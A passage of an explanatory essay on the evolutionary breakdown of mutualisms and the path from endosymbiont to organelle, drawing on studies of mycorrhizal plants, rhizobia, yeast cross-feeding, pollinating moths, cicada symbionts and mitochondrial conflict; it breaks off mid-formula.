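Mutualisms between plants and pollinators can end in parasitism, abandonment or extinction. Some moths descend from pollinators but now only eat the plant's seeds. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) note in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* that some flowering plants stopped relying on animals and now scatter large amounts of fine pollen on the wind. If every wasp able to pollinate a fig species died out, the fig would set no more seed and would eventually die out too. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists a switch to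 a new partner as a separate kind of breakdown, though for the partner left behind it amounts to abandonment.

One ending can also lead to another. A host may abandon a partner because it has become a parasite, or a new parasite may die out along with the host it has weakened. A lineage's final state therefore doesn't always show what went wrong first.

### Reading breakdowns from family trees

Most breakdowns of mutualisms happened long before anyone could observe them, so biologists infer them from family trees of living species, built by comparing DNA. If one plant species has no fungi in its roots but all its close relatives do, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had fungi and this one lineage lost them. A similar gap on a distant branch of the tree would count as a second, independent loss.

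In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus applied this method to a tree of 350 bacterial species. They inferred that free-living bacteria began living with hosts at least 42 times, 32 times as parasites and nine times as mutualists. Three more lineages seem to have changed from parasites into mutualists. Mutualism therefore arose about twelve times, but they found only two lineages that stopped being mutualists, one that became parasitic and one that returned to living free.

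Of 14 well-studied partnerships examined closely, four showed signs of breakdown: those involving the rhizobia of legumes, the glowing bacteria of squid, the gut bacteria of stinkbugs, and the bacteria that make antibiotics on the bodies of fungus-farming ants. In all four, bacteria had gone back to living free, which was possible because they could already survive outside their hosts for long periods. Some rhizobia had lost the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen.

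These counts come from a sparse sample, because the tree included only bacteria with sequenced genomes, which favours species of medical or commercial interest. Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. A tree of living species has no branches for extinct lineages, so partnerships that ended in extinction are almost invisible. The bias can also distort a comparison between the other two endings, parasitism and abandonment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 mutualisms turned parasitic and 20 ended in abandonment. If 18 of the new parasites soon died out, but only five of the lineages that had left their partners did, a biologist today would count two shifts to parasitism and 15 abandonments, although the two had been equally common.

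Sachs and colleagues acknowledge that shifts to parasitism could be scarce either because bacterial mutualisms are robust or because lineages that turn parasitic soon go extinct or change again. This uncertainty weakens their bolder claim that the record refutes theories in which cheats take over. Short periods of parasitism, like those in the simulations by Grasso and colleagues, would also leave no trace on a family tree.

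### Plants that gave up their fungi

The most thorough study of abandoned mutualisms concerns plants and the arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi in their roots. Between 10 and 20 per cent of plant species do not associate with these fungi. Werner and colleagues gathered records for 3,736 species of seed plant and used a family tree to estimate when lineages had lost their fungi.

Werner and colleagues allowed for hidden differences between lineages in how readily they lose or regain their fungi, whereas a simple model of this kind would assume the same rates for all. The version that best fitted the data had three classes of lineage. In the largest, with about 2,600 of the species, the partnership was very stable. In another, with about 830, lineages gained and lost fungi fairly easily. In the third, with about 290, living without the fungi had itself become stable. The common ancestor of seed plants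 almost certainly had the fungi, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years.

The team estimated that plants had completely and lastingly lost the partnership about 25 times. This estimate depends on the shape of the family tree, so they repeated the analysis on 100 versions of the tree. The median was 25.4 losses, with a standard deviation of 7.7.

They then asked whether the plants that lost these fungi had found a replacement. Some had another partner that supplied nutrients, such as a different type of fungus or nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others got nutrients without a mutualist. Carnivorous plants trap insects, some plants grow dense clusters of fine roots that extract scarce phosphorus, and parasitic plants take what they need from other plants or from fungi. In the sample, 820 species had another partner and 109 had one of the other strategies. A model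 that linked the loss of the fungi and the evolution of alternatives fitted the data far better than one that treated them as independent.

A plant lineage could have only the original fungi, only an alternative, both, or neither, and only the first two states tended to last. Lineages with both usually lost one, perhaps because the two partners provided similar benefits and the plant had to feed both. Lineages with neither were also unstable. All of them, including many relatives of cabbage, lost their fungi within the past 30 million years, whereas pines switched to a different type of fungus more than 200 million years ago. Plants that lose their fungi without a replacement probably either die out or take the fungi back.

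Some of those plants may have an unnoticed replacement. Researchers recently found that one member of the cabbage family gets phosphate from an unrelated fungus. Misidentified fungi are another source of error, but the main results held when Werner and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the reports of fungi, and a quarter of the reports of their absence, were wrong.

Plants had replaced the fungi with another cooperative partner in most of the 25 cases, according to the University of Oxford's *Plant relationships breakdown when they meet new 'fungi'*. Some lineages seem to have acquired the alternative before abandoning the fungi, while others lost the fungi first and were lucky enough to evolve an alternative before they died out.

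The study is less informative about why plants abandoned their fungi. Some may have done so because the fungi had turned parasitic, but those cases would look the same on the evolutionary tree as any other switch. Some of the plants became parasites themselves, often of a third species. The count of 25 is a lower bound because the team included only plants that gave up every arbuscular mycorrhizal fungus and then survived. Plants must have dropped particular species of fungus far more often.

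### When help loses its value

Researchers can use family trees to show that abandoning a partner is associated with having alternatives, and experiments to show what happens as a partner's help becomes less valuable. Nitrogen fertiliser is a good test because it gives legumes the same nutrient that their rhizobia supply.

Researchers at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan had fertilised one plot in each of six pairs for more than two decades and left the other unfertilised. Dylan Weese, Katy Heath, Jennifer Lau and a colleague collected rhizobia from legumes in both kinds of plot and tested them on plants in a greenhouse. The University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* reported in 2015 that plants given rhizobia from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and significantly less chlorophyll than plants given rhizobia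 from the unfertilised ones. Both kinds of plot contained the same families of rhizobia, so the researchers concluded that the bacteria in the fertilised plots had evolved to be less helpful.

Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the site after 33 years of fertiliser. This time they gave clover seedlings a little of the soil, with all its microbes, and no extra nitrogen. Seedlings given soil from fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less above ground. The type of rhizobium that clover mostly relies on was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and the rhizobia that did enter the nodules were far more likely to carry a set of symbiosis genes that makes them poor partners.

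Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to rarer partners and half to worse ones, but their estimates are too uncertain to support an exact split. Rarity had the larger estimated effect (0.44 standard deviations, versus 0.25 for worse partners), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the effect of worse partners narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

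It is also unclear how fertiliser causes these changes. Nitrogen makes other plants grow taller, so legumes get less light and become scarcer. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment designed to separate these effects. Weaker sanctions might be to blame, since a plant with plenty of nitrogen depends less on how well its bacteria perform. But in the soybean experiments, nitrate made sanctions more severe, which should have favoured better bacteria. No one knows whether the decline would reverse if the fertiliser stopped, as Lau acknowledged to LTER, the American network of long-term ecological research sites.

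The experiments are good evidence that a mutualism can deteriorate within decades, but they don't show that the rhizobia became parasites. The experiments compared two sets of rhizobia, so a clover plant with the poorer set might still have done better than one with no rhizobia. They also don't show whether the bacteria gained by helping less, as cheats would.

Other mutualisms show a similar pattern to legumes. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined results from many studies of partnerships such as plants with root fungi and corals with algae. On land and at sea, extra nutrients generally benefited the partner that photosynthesises, at the expense of the one it feeds.

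### Two yeasts and one dial

In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (2016), Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues followed a partnership from mutual dependence to the displacement of one partner. They used two strains of baker's yeast that other researchers had engineered to need each other. One could not make the amino acid tryptophan but leaked leucine, another amino acid, and the other did the reverse. Every day the team moved a tenth of each culture into fresh liquid, so a strain had to grow tenfold between transfers to maintain its numbers. They varied only the amount of the two amino acids in the fresh liquid.

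With no leucine or tryptophan added, both strains died out. With a little, they formed an obligate mutualism. With more, first one strain and then both could survive alone, but they still grew better together. Above that, the relationship became parasitic: the strain that needed leucine still benefited from the other's presence, while the strain that needed tryptophan would have grown better alone. At higher levels, each strain limited the other's growth, and at the highest, one eliminated the other.

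A simple model explains the sequence. Let *X* be the density of the strain that needs tryptophan, *Y* the density of its partner, and *a* the amount of amino acid added, all in the model's own units. Then

rate of change of *X* = *X* × (*Y* + *a*) / (*Y* + *a* + 0.12) × (1 − *X* − *Y*) − 0.5 × *X*

The fraction is the share of the strain's maximum growth rate that the available tryptophan allows. The next bracket is the room left in the culture, and the last term is the loss from daily dilution. The partner's density and the added amino acid appear in the same sum, so one can replace the other. If *a* is 0, a partner at a density of 0.12 raises the fraction from 0 to 0.5, which allows the strain to grow. If *a* is 1, the same partner raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. The partner still takes up 12 per cent of the room, so it competes as strongly as before while providing almost no benefit.

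The relationship became parasitic without either strain changing its behaviour. Both went on leaking amino acids as before, and the experiment was too short for evolution to play much part. The strain harmed during the parasitic stage grew faster than the other when nothing was scarce, and at the highest concentrations it displaced the strain that had been benefiting at its expense.

The two strains were almost identical and competed for all the same food, unlike most partners in nature. Jeff Gore, who led the work, told MIT News (*A mutual breakdown*) that the overlap in what two species need probably determines how far their relationship will deteriorate when conditions improve. When the team reduced the overlap in their model, the strains remained mutualists over a wider range of conditions. Clownfish and anemones, for example, have little to compete over, so they would probably not drive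 each other out.

Hoek and colleagues also found that when amino acids were so scarce that the partnership was close to collapse, the two strains quickly settled into equal numbers, but the total population recovered slowly from a disturbance. Cultures that started too small or too unbalanced died out. When amino acids were plentiful, the total recovered quickly but the balance between the strains settled slowly. An observer could therefore use these speeds to get some idea of which kind of trouble was coming, without separating the partners to see how each did alone.

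Mutualisms can also break down when partners become too rare to be worth waiting for. In a group of tropical plants that house ants, *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability* suggests that changes in partner abundance may often have led plants that accept many ant species to lose their mutualism with ants. Hardship can also make dependence a liability. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports that a mutualism between two interdependent bacteria broke down when researchers exposed them to severe stress. It attributes this to dependence limiting how each could adapt, so that becoming self-sufficient could be the better way to survive. In plants, yeast and bacteria, what matters is whether the benefits of a partner still outweigh the drawbacks, and both better conditions and hardship can change that.

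### A moth that stopped pollinating

Some mutualists do become parasites, and some of the best examples are insects that pollinate flowers and lay eggs in them. *Glochidion* trees in tropical Asia depend on small moths of the genus *Epicephala*. A female moth gathers pollen with her proboscis, lays an egg in a female flower and then pollinates it, so that her larva will have seeds to eat. The larva eats only some of the seeds, leaving the tree with the rest.

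Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater*, studied one *Glochidion* tree species and its moths on the Chinese island of Hainan. They watched the moths for more than 1,000 hours and raised 705 adults from larvae in the fruit. About 89 per cent belonged to a species that pollinates the tree. Almost 11 per cent belonged to another, *Epicephala impolliniferens*, which lays eggs in the flowers but was never seen to collect or deliver pollen. Its proboscis lacks the tiny hairs that hold pollen in the other species, and none of the 14 egg-laying females examined carried pollen.

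On a family tree of 40 moth species, *E. impolliniferens* sits among moths that pollinate *Glochidion*. Its ancestors therefore probably pollinated too, and the lineage later lost the habit and the hairs. It is not especially closely related to the common pollinator on its host plant, so it may have evolved on another host and later moved to this one. Wang and colleagues did not find out what caused the loss of pollination.

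The moth is a parasite of the tree because it takes seeds and gives nothing back. But the mutualism between the tree and its main pollinator has survived. The moth depends on that mutualism, because no other insects can pollinate these flowers, and without pollination its larvae would have no seeds to eat. A lineage that turns parasitic can therefore burden a mutualism without ending it.

### Are mutualisms fragile?

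Theorists have long suspected that mutualisms are precarious, because natural selection should favour partners that help less. *Mutualisms in a changing world* adds that rapid environmental change could also break up partnerships, and that the damage could spread from one species to the next because partners depend on each other.

Megan Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had largely assumed that cheats threaten mutualisms. If the threat were as serious as theory suggests, they should find cheats that leave more offspring than cooperators, and evolutionary trees should contain many mutualisms that turned parasitic. Evidence of both is scarce. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review by Jones, Friesen and colleagues, found little sign of such cheats. The bacterial tree contained just one shift from mutualism to parasitism.

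A mutualism can last for a very long time without one partner absorbing the other. *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (Kiers and van der Heijden, 2006) puts the partnership between land plants and their root fungi at 450 million years. Pines have lived with their newer fungal partners for more than 200 million years, and figs with their wasps for about 75 million. In all three, the partners are still separate organisms that reproduce separately. Merging does not guarantee permanence, since one lineage of single-celled organisms has lost its mitochondria.

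Survivorship bias limits what these ages can show, since nobody knows how many similar partnerships failed early. The ages also describe whole groups of species. Many plants and fungi have died out or changed partners over the 450 million years that the general arrangement has lasted, so we can't use its age to predict how any particular pair will fare.

A mutualism may also be stable even when the temptation to cheat is strong, because sanctions and other safeguards keep cheats rare, just as a low burglary rate may reflect good locks. Removing the safeguards could then be dangerous even in a partnership with no history of cheating. Frederickson provides strong evidence against the idea that existing mutualisms are constantly about to collapse, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a new partnership that had not yet acquired safeguards.

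The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different threats. Established mutualisms have mostly withstood cheats, at least in the record that survives. They have been more vulnerable to changes that make a partner unnecessary, too rare or too great a drain on resources. The fertilised plots in Michigan suggest that such changes can do damage within a few decades.

Abandonment is the most common ending that biologists can count, if it includes switching to a new partner. It accounts for all four breakdowns in the well-studied bacterial partnerships and most of the 25 or so among plants. Shifts to parasitism are rare in the same records, though probably undercounted, and extinctions are too poorly recorded to compare. Lasting abandonment is associated with having another partner, a new way of getting the same benefit, or the ability to live alone. A partner can therefore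 be abandoned even if neither side has cheated, which matters for any comparison with AI systems that might one day manage without human help.

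## How does an independent organism become part of another?

Plants still reproduce separately from their root fungi, but in a few partnerships one organism has become part of the other. Mitochondria began as bacteria living inside other cells more than 1.5 billion years ago, and so did chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants.

An endosymbiont is an organism living inside the cells or body of another, and an organelle is a working part of a cell. Most biologists separate the two by where their proteins come from. An endosymbiont makes its own proteins, though it may get all its food from its host, while an organelle also takes in proteins made from genes in the host's nucleus, the compartment that holds most of the cell's DNA. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) describes this boundary and a growing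 number of partnerships that blur it.

### Capture and inheritance

Nobody knows how the ancestor of mitochondria got inside its host. DNA comparisons place it in or next to the alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria. The host was probably an archaeon, a member of a separate group of small, simple cells. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter, compares several accounts of how the two came together. In one, the ancestor resembled the Rickettsiales, bacteria that live as parasites inside other cells, and began by taking energy from its host. In another, it gave off hydrogen as waste, and the host lived on the hydrogen. The origin of chloroplasts is clearer. According to *Living together* (Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek, 2026), a cell that already had mitochondria took in a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic bacterium, most likely in fresh water or on land.

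Endosymbiosis can begin without benefiting the captured organism. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, consider mutual benefit an unlikely starting point, because two unrelated species would both have to gain and have closely aligned interests from the start. If the host can keep the captured organism, the host's gain is enough to explain the association.

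The association ends when the host dies unless the host's offspring also receive the symbiont. A single-celled host has to pass at least one symbiont to each daughter cell when it divides. Cicadas place a small packet of microbes in each egg. This process, called vertical transmission, ties the partners' success together and cuts the symbiont off from the rest of its species.

A symbiont can start to lose its independence almost at once. Researchers moved *Vibrio fischeri*, the bacterium that makes bobtail squid glow, into unfamiliar squid species and let it evolve there. Mutations in a single gene that regulates several others helped the bacteria colonise the squid and evade their immune systems, but made the bacteria less fit outside a host. Brockhurst and colleagues expect trade-offs like this to dominate the early stages of an endosymbiosis. The slow decay of unused genes becomes more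 important later.

### Muller's ratchet

Inherited symbionts live in small populations, reproduce by copying themselves, and exchange little or no DNA with outsiders. As a result, they accumulate harmful mutations, a process biologists call Muller's ratchet.

Suppose only three of the bacteria in an insect carry no harmful mutations, and each leaves one descendant on average, with the number varying at random. The chance that a particular one leaves none is 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. The chance that all three leave none is 1/*e*³, or about 5 per cent. With 30 undamaged bacteria, the chance that all leave none would be 1/*e*³⁰, less than one in a trillion.

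Once the last undamaged bacterium has died without descendants, every member of the population carries at least one harmful mutation. Bacteria that swap DNA can combine two genomes damaged in different places into an undamaged one. An isolated population has to wait for a very rare mutation that exactly reverses the damage. Before that happens, chance may also eliminate the bacteria with only one harmful mutation, and then those with only two.

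Symbionts also lose genes whose products the host supplies. According to *Selection Maintains Photosynthesis in a Symbiotic Cyanobacterium*, this loss usually begins when mobile elements spread. These are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places and disable the genes they land in. The symbiont later loses the mobile elements and the broken genes, so its genome shrinks.

*Nardonella*, a bacterium that has lived in weevils for more than 100 million years, has only about 200 protein-coding genes left. Nearly all of them are for copying and reading its own DNA or for making tyrosine, which the weevil uses to build its hard outer covering. The bacterium has lost the gene for the last step in making tyrosine, but the weevil makes enzymes that can carry out that step. Researchers have reported finding these enzymes inside the bacteria, although this needs confirmation.

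### Moving genes and importing proteins

Some of the genes a symbiont loses move into the host's nucleus. In 2004 Jeremy Timmis and colleagues reviewed evidence that pieces of organelle DNA continue to enter the nucleus and become part of the host's chromosomes. Timmis's group had observed this in tobacco, where a gene they had inserted into the chloroplasts turned up in the nucleus of about one pollen grain in 16,000.

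A gene copied into the nucleus does nothing for the organelle until the host can read it and deliver the protein. Most proteins bound for mitochondria and chloroplasts carry a tag at one end, called a transit peptide. Receptors on the organelle's surface bind the tag, and channels carry the protein across the membranes. Once delivery works, the cell has two usable copies of the gene. If a mutation then destroys the organelle's copy, the cell survives with only the copy in the nucleus.

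Bacteria have machinery for exporting proteins, but they cannot simply run it in reverse to import them. Sørensen and colleagues think the difficulty of building an import system is one of the main obstacles to a bacterium becoming an organelle.

Mitochondria have lost most of their ancestor's genes. *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living alphaproteobacterium, has nearly 3,800 genes. If the ancestor of mitochondria resembled the Rickettsiales, its genome had already shrunk to about 1,200 genes when it entered its host. No mitochondrion today encodes more than 66 proteins. Human mitochondria encode 13 and import more than a thousand others.

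Some of the proteins that an organelle imports come from genes that never belonged to the symbiont. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* has photosynthetic organelles called chromatophores, which evolved from a different cyanobacterium than chloroplasts did. About 60 genes in the amoeba's nucleus came from the chromatophore's ancestor, and about 170 came from other bacteria. But most of the proteins that the chromatophore imports come from the host's original genes. A symbiont can therefore become an organelle even if few of its genes move to the nucleus.

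### The point of no return

A symbiont that can no longer make an amino acid might still live outside its host if someone supplied that amino acid. It could not do so once it needed a protein that only the host can make, because no ordinary nutrient can replace that protein. *Endosymbiosis* argues that the ancestor of mitochondria would have been unable to live without its host once a single essential gene had moved to the host's genome and the original had been lost.

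In practice, a symbiont probably loses any realistic chance of living independently earlier. With only a few hundred genes, it would have to find every nutrient it could no longer make, while competing with many bacteria that could still make those nutrients themselves.

The host becomes dependent separately, when it loses an ability that the symbiont also has. The ancestors of complex cells stopped making energy at their outer membrane and relied on mitochondria instead. Each partner can lose a different ability by chance without either ending up better off, so mutual dependence is not evidence of mutual benefit. The host may be able to end its dependence if it finds a substitute, but the organelle cannot recover the genes it has lost.

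### Controlling division

A symbiont that divides faster than its host will overrun it, and one that divides more slowly will eventually be missing from some of the host's offspring. Several hosts have acquired control over when their symbionts divide. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of insects, carries exactly one bacterium, which divides just before its host does. Researchers have found seven host-made proteins in or around the bacterium. Three gather where it splits, and two of these resemble proteins that help mitochondria and chloroplasts divide.

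Hosts can therefore control a symbiont's division well before they supply it with large numbers of proteins. Some may have the means to do so before the symbiont arrives. About 20 million years ago, cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium. They control its growth with an antimicrobial peptide (a short protein) that weevils had probably already used on *Nardonella*. An existing tool like this gives a new partnership early protection that it would otherwise lack.

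### Organelles at different stages

The nitroplast is the most recently recognised organelle. In 1998 the marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found DNA in the Pacific from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium, which turned out to live inside a single-celled alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Tyler Coale, Zehr and colleagues reported that the cyanobacterium, now called the nitroplast, imports proteins encoded by the alga's genes and divides in step with the alga's other organelles. The alga makes about half of the proteins the nitroplast needs, according to the Advanced Light Source, the Californian X-ray facility where the team imaged the cells.

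Figures from Sørensen and colleagues' 2024 review allow a rough comparison with other organelles and with the spheroid body, a nitrogen-fixing endosymbiont of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Where the table gives a genome's length, a million DNA letters contains very roughly a thousand bacterial genes.

| Partner | Approximate age | What remains of its genome | Host-made proteins found |
|---|---|---|---|
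| Mitochondrion | More than 1.5 billion years | At most 66 protein-coding genes | Hundreds or more |
| Chloroplast | More than 1.5 billion years | At most 240 protein-coding genes | Hundreds or more |
| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 90–140 million years | About 870 protein-coding genes | Hundreds |
| Nitroplast | About 91 million years | 1.4 million DNA letters | More than 350 |
| Spheroid body | 12–35 million years | 2.5–3 million DNA letters | Six |

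The six proteins in the last row may have crossed only the membrane that the diatom wraps around its symbiont, without entering the bacterium. Karnkowska and colleagues therefore do not count the spheroid body as an organelle. They classify the nitroplast as the fourth case in which a captured bacterium became an organelle with a new function, after mitochondria, chloroplasts and the chromatophore.

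Age alone does not determine whether an endosymbiont becomes an organelle. The bacterium *Buchnera* has lived inside aphids for more than 100 million years, yet researchers have found no large-scale import of aphid proteins into it. Becoming an organelle also does not guarantee that the host lineage will produce many species. The group descended from the first cell with chloroplasts has between 450,000 and 500,000 living species, while the amoebae with chromatophores have produced only a handful.

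The nitroplast also casts doubt on the idea that organelles are permanent, because the alga can lose it in the laboratory when researchers supply nitrogen compounds. Some plants can likewise manage without their fungi when the environment provides the same benefit. The nitroplast, however, cannot live outside the alga. It depends on the alga's proteins and has lost the genes for photosynthesis and for turning carbon dioxide into food, although researchers have found no genes that moved from it to the alga's nucleus.

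### A partner that fell apart

Cicadas feed on plant sap, which contains too little of some essential nutrients, and rely on microbes to supply them. One of these microbes is *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium with a tiny genome. In many cicada species, its population has split into several lineages, each with a different subset of the original genes. A cell can survive without a gene as long as its neighbours still supply the gene's product. Once different cells have lost different genes, none can survive without the others, and the cicada needs them all.

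*No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* reports that the combined lineages have the same genes as their single ancestor, so the split has given the cicada no new genes. It has also left some genes in only a small fraction of the bacterial cells, and the bacteria do not compensate by transcribing those genes more.

A cicada egg now has to receive every *Hodgkinia* lineage, and *Hodgkinia* cells have become more numerous as each has become less capable. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* (Campbell, Łukasik et al., 2018) reports that cicadas with a single lineage put about as many *Hodgkinia* cells in each egg as cells of *Sulcia*, their other bacterial symbiont. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* reports 2.4 *Hodgkinia* cells for each *Sulcia*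 cell in cicadas with six lineages, and 11.2 in the species with the most complex set.

Some cicadas have escaped this burden by replacing *Hodgkinia*. In 2018 Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported that several groups of Japanese cicadas had lost it and now carried fungi descended from cicada parasites. Because *Hodgkinia* could not live anywhere else, it died out in those hosts. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas* compared the family trees of the insects and their microbes. The tree for *Sulcia* largely matched that of the cicadas, as expected after long inheritance from parent to offspring. The fungi's tree mostly did not, which suggests that cicadas acquired them several separate times.

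### Cells that lost their mitochondria

A host can also lose an organelle that originated more than a billion years ago. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a species of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. *Endosymbiosis* notes that it still has the elaborate internal structure typical of complex cells and swims with four flagella, whip-like tails that use a lot of energy. It gets that energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen.

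The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had relied on mitochondria for iron–sulfur clusters as well as energy. These clusters are small components that many proteins need to function. *Giardia*, a gut parasite, still has reduced mitochondria that make them, even though these mitochondria no longer release energy. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that let them make the clusters elsewhere in the cell, which removed the last known reason to keep the organelle.

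Plants that lost their root fungi usually had a substitute too, but complex cells have lost their mitochondria only in extremely rare cases. In those cases, a low-oxygen environment had already made the mitochondria's main function less useful. Most complex cells could not survive without them.

### Endosymbionts made in the laboratory

Natural partnerships passed through their early stages long ago, but biologists can watch these stages in laboratory experiments. The first example was an accident in the 1960s, when bacteria infected amoebae in Kwang Jeon's laboratory and at first killed many of them. Several years later, the surviving amoebae could no longer live without the bacteria. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, discuss what biologists call "addictive symbiosis", in which partners come to need each other even though one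 or both may be no better off than before they met.

Later researchers chose the partners. In 2018 Angad Mehta and colleagues put *E. coli* that could not make vitamin B1 into yeast that could not produce enough energy. The bacteria supplied energy and the yeast supplied the vitamin, and the combination lasted for more than 40 doublings. Brockhurst and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers gave a plant pathogen the symbiosis genes of a nitrogen-fixing bacterium. As the pathogen evolved, it lost much of the machinery it had used to cause disease and became able to live in root nodules. That loss probably makes it hard for the bacterium to live as a pathogen again.

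In 2024 Gabriel Giger and colleagues at ETH Zurich injected bacteria into the cells of a fungus. When they injected *E. coli*, the fungus walled off the infected parts. Another bacterium, which naturally lives inside a related strain of fungus, entered some of the spores and so passed to the next generation. Few of these spores germinated at first. The team kept selecting spores that contained the bacteria, and over successive generations the fungus adapted and survived much better.

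These experiments support the view that new endosymbioses usually harm at least one partner at first. They also show that an endosymbiosis can depend on an outsider, since the fungus would probably have lost its bacteria without the researchers' selection. None of the experiments has produced an organelle.

### Conflict after the merger

Mitochondria and the nucleus have shared cells for more than a billion years, but the evolutionary interests of their genes are still not identical. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue that a shared fate reduces conflict without removing it. A shared fate also favours the evolution of ways to suppress selfish behaviour, because each partner now benefits from protecting the partnership.

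The conflict was probably strongest when early complex cells began to reproduce sexually. Two cells of equal size fused, and each contributed its own mitochondria. A mitochondrion that copied itself faster than the others could then displace them in the offspring, even if it produced less energy and harmed the cell. Modelling by Ågren and colleagues suggests that these conditions strongly favoured selfish organelles, and then favoured inheritance from only one parent, which limits them. Mitochondria from one parent are nearly identical, so a selfish variant has few different ones to displace.

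Some evidence comes from *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga whose two mating types produce sex cells of the same size. One mating type passes on the mitochondria and the other passes on the chloroplasts, and the alga eliminates the unwanted organelles at different times and by different mechanisms. Ågren and colleagues suggest that selfishness and its suppression may have evolved separately in mitochondria and chloroplasts. They accept that other factors may have contributed to inheritance from one parent. This form of inheritance has exceptions, and *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes increasingly common reports of animals inheriting mitochondria from their fathers.

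This form of policing created a new conflict. Most plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant uses the freed resources to make more seeds.

Suppose that an ordinary plant sets 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A second plant, with a mitochondrial gene that blocks pollen production, sets 110 seeds and fathers none. Its mitochondria do 10 per cent better, because 110 offspring inherit them instead of 100. Its nuclear genes do much worse. Each offspring receives half of a parent's nuclear genes, so the ordinary plant passes on the equivalent of (100 + 100) / 2 = 100 full sets, and the second plant only 110 / 2 = 55. A nuclear gene that restores pollen production can therefore spread even if it slightly reduces the number of seeds.

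Nuclear genes of this kind have evolved in many plants, and they can hide the conflict completely. Biologists rarely see male sterility in wild populations of *Mimulus guttatus*, a monkeyflower, but when they cross it with a closely related species, some of the offspring are male-sterile. These hybrids probably inherited the sterilising mitochondria without all the nuclear genes that normally suppress them. The apparent lack of conflict in the wild therefore depends on suppression, as the stability of Frederickson's mutualisms may depend on sanctions.

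Animal mitochondria cause less trouble, possibly because they have so few genes left. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that many insects inherit through their eggs, has far more genes. It kills male eggs in a range of insects, since males cannot pass it on. In one butterfly species, it can reduce males to a few per cent of the population, but a nuclear gene that protects males can spread within a few generations. *Wolbachia* depends on its host's reproduction just as mitochondria do, yet most biologists classify it as a parasite.

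### Did the absorbed partner gain?

In a 2017 paper subtitled "The feeling is not mutual", Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued that endosymbiosis is often better understood as exploitation, usually of the symbiont by the host. Many accounts instead treat it as an exchange in which the host receives a service and the symbiont receives food and shelter. Keeling and McCutcheon argued that a long and stable association does not establish that both sides benefit.

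The algae that live inside corals fit this description well. Sørensen and colleagues (2019) report in a review that free-living algae of this kind double every 3 days, while those inside corals take 70 to 100 days. The algae give up about 95 per cent of the sugar they make, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, drew a similar conclusion from the slower growth of algae inside *Paramecium bursaria*.

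The freshwater bacterium *Polynucleobacter* often lives inside *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism. The University of British Columbia's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) compares the bacterium to a hostage. Karnkowska and colleagues report that *Euplotes* frequently replaces its endosymbionts with new ones from outside. A bacterium that enters *Euplotes* may help sustain the partnership without leaving descendants that remain in it.

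Growth in a laboratory flask may be an unfair comparison with life in a host, because microbes outside a host normally face predators, viruses and competitors. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, examined this argument and found that protection from competition and predation was not a general benefit. Some symbionts did receive nutrients from their hosts, but researchers had not always shown that these raised the symbionts' fitness. A later analysis that combined many studies, *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, found no support for the idea that symbionts gain from living with a host. It found no general loss either, which conflicts with the claim that hosts always exploit their symbionts.

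Lynch and colleagues offer a theoretical challenge to Keeling and McCutcheon's view. In their model, hosts and symbionts already depend on each other completely, and each can evolve to give more or take more. The symbiont usually ends up exploiting the host, because symbionts that take more outcompete the others inside the same cell. Chance weakens this competition in small populations, but contact between hosts has a large effect on the size of the population in which the symbionts compete:

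effective number of symbionts = *K* + 2*Nm*

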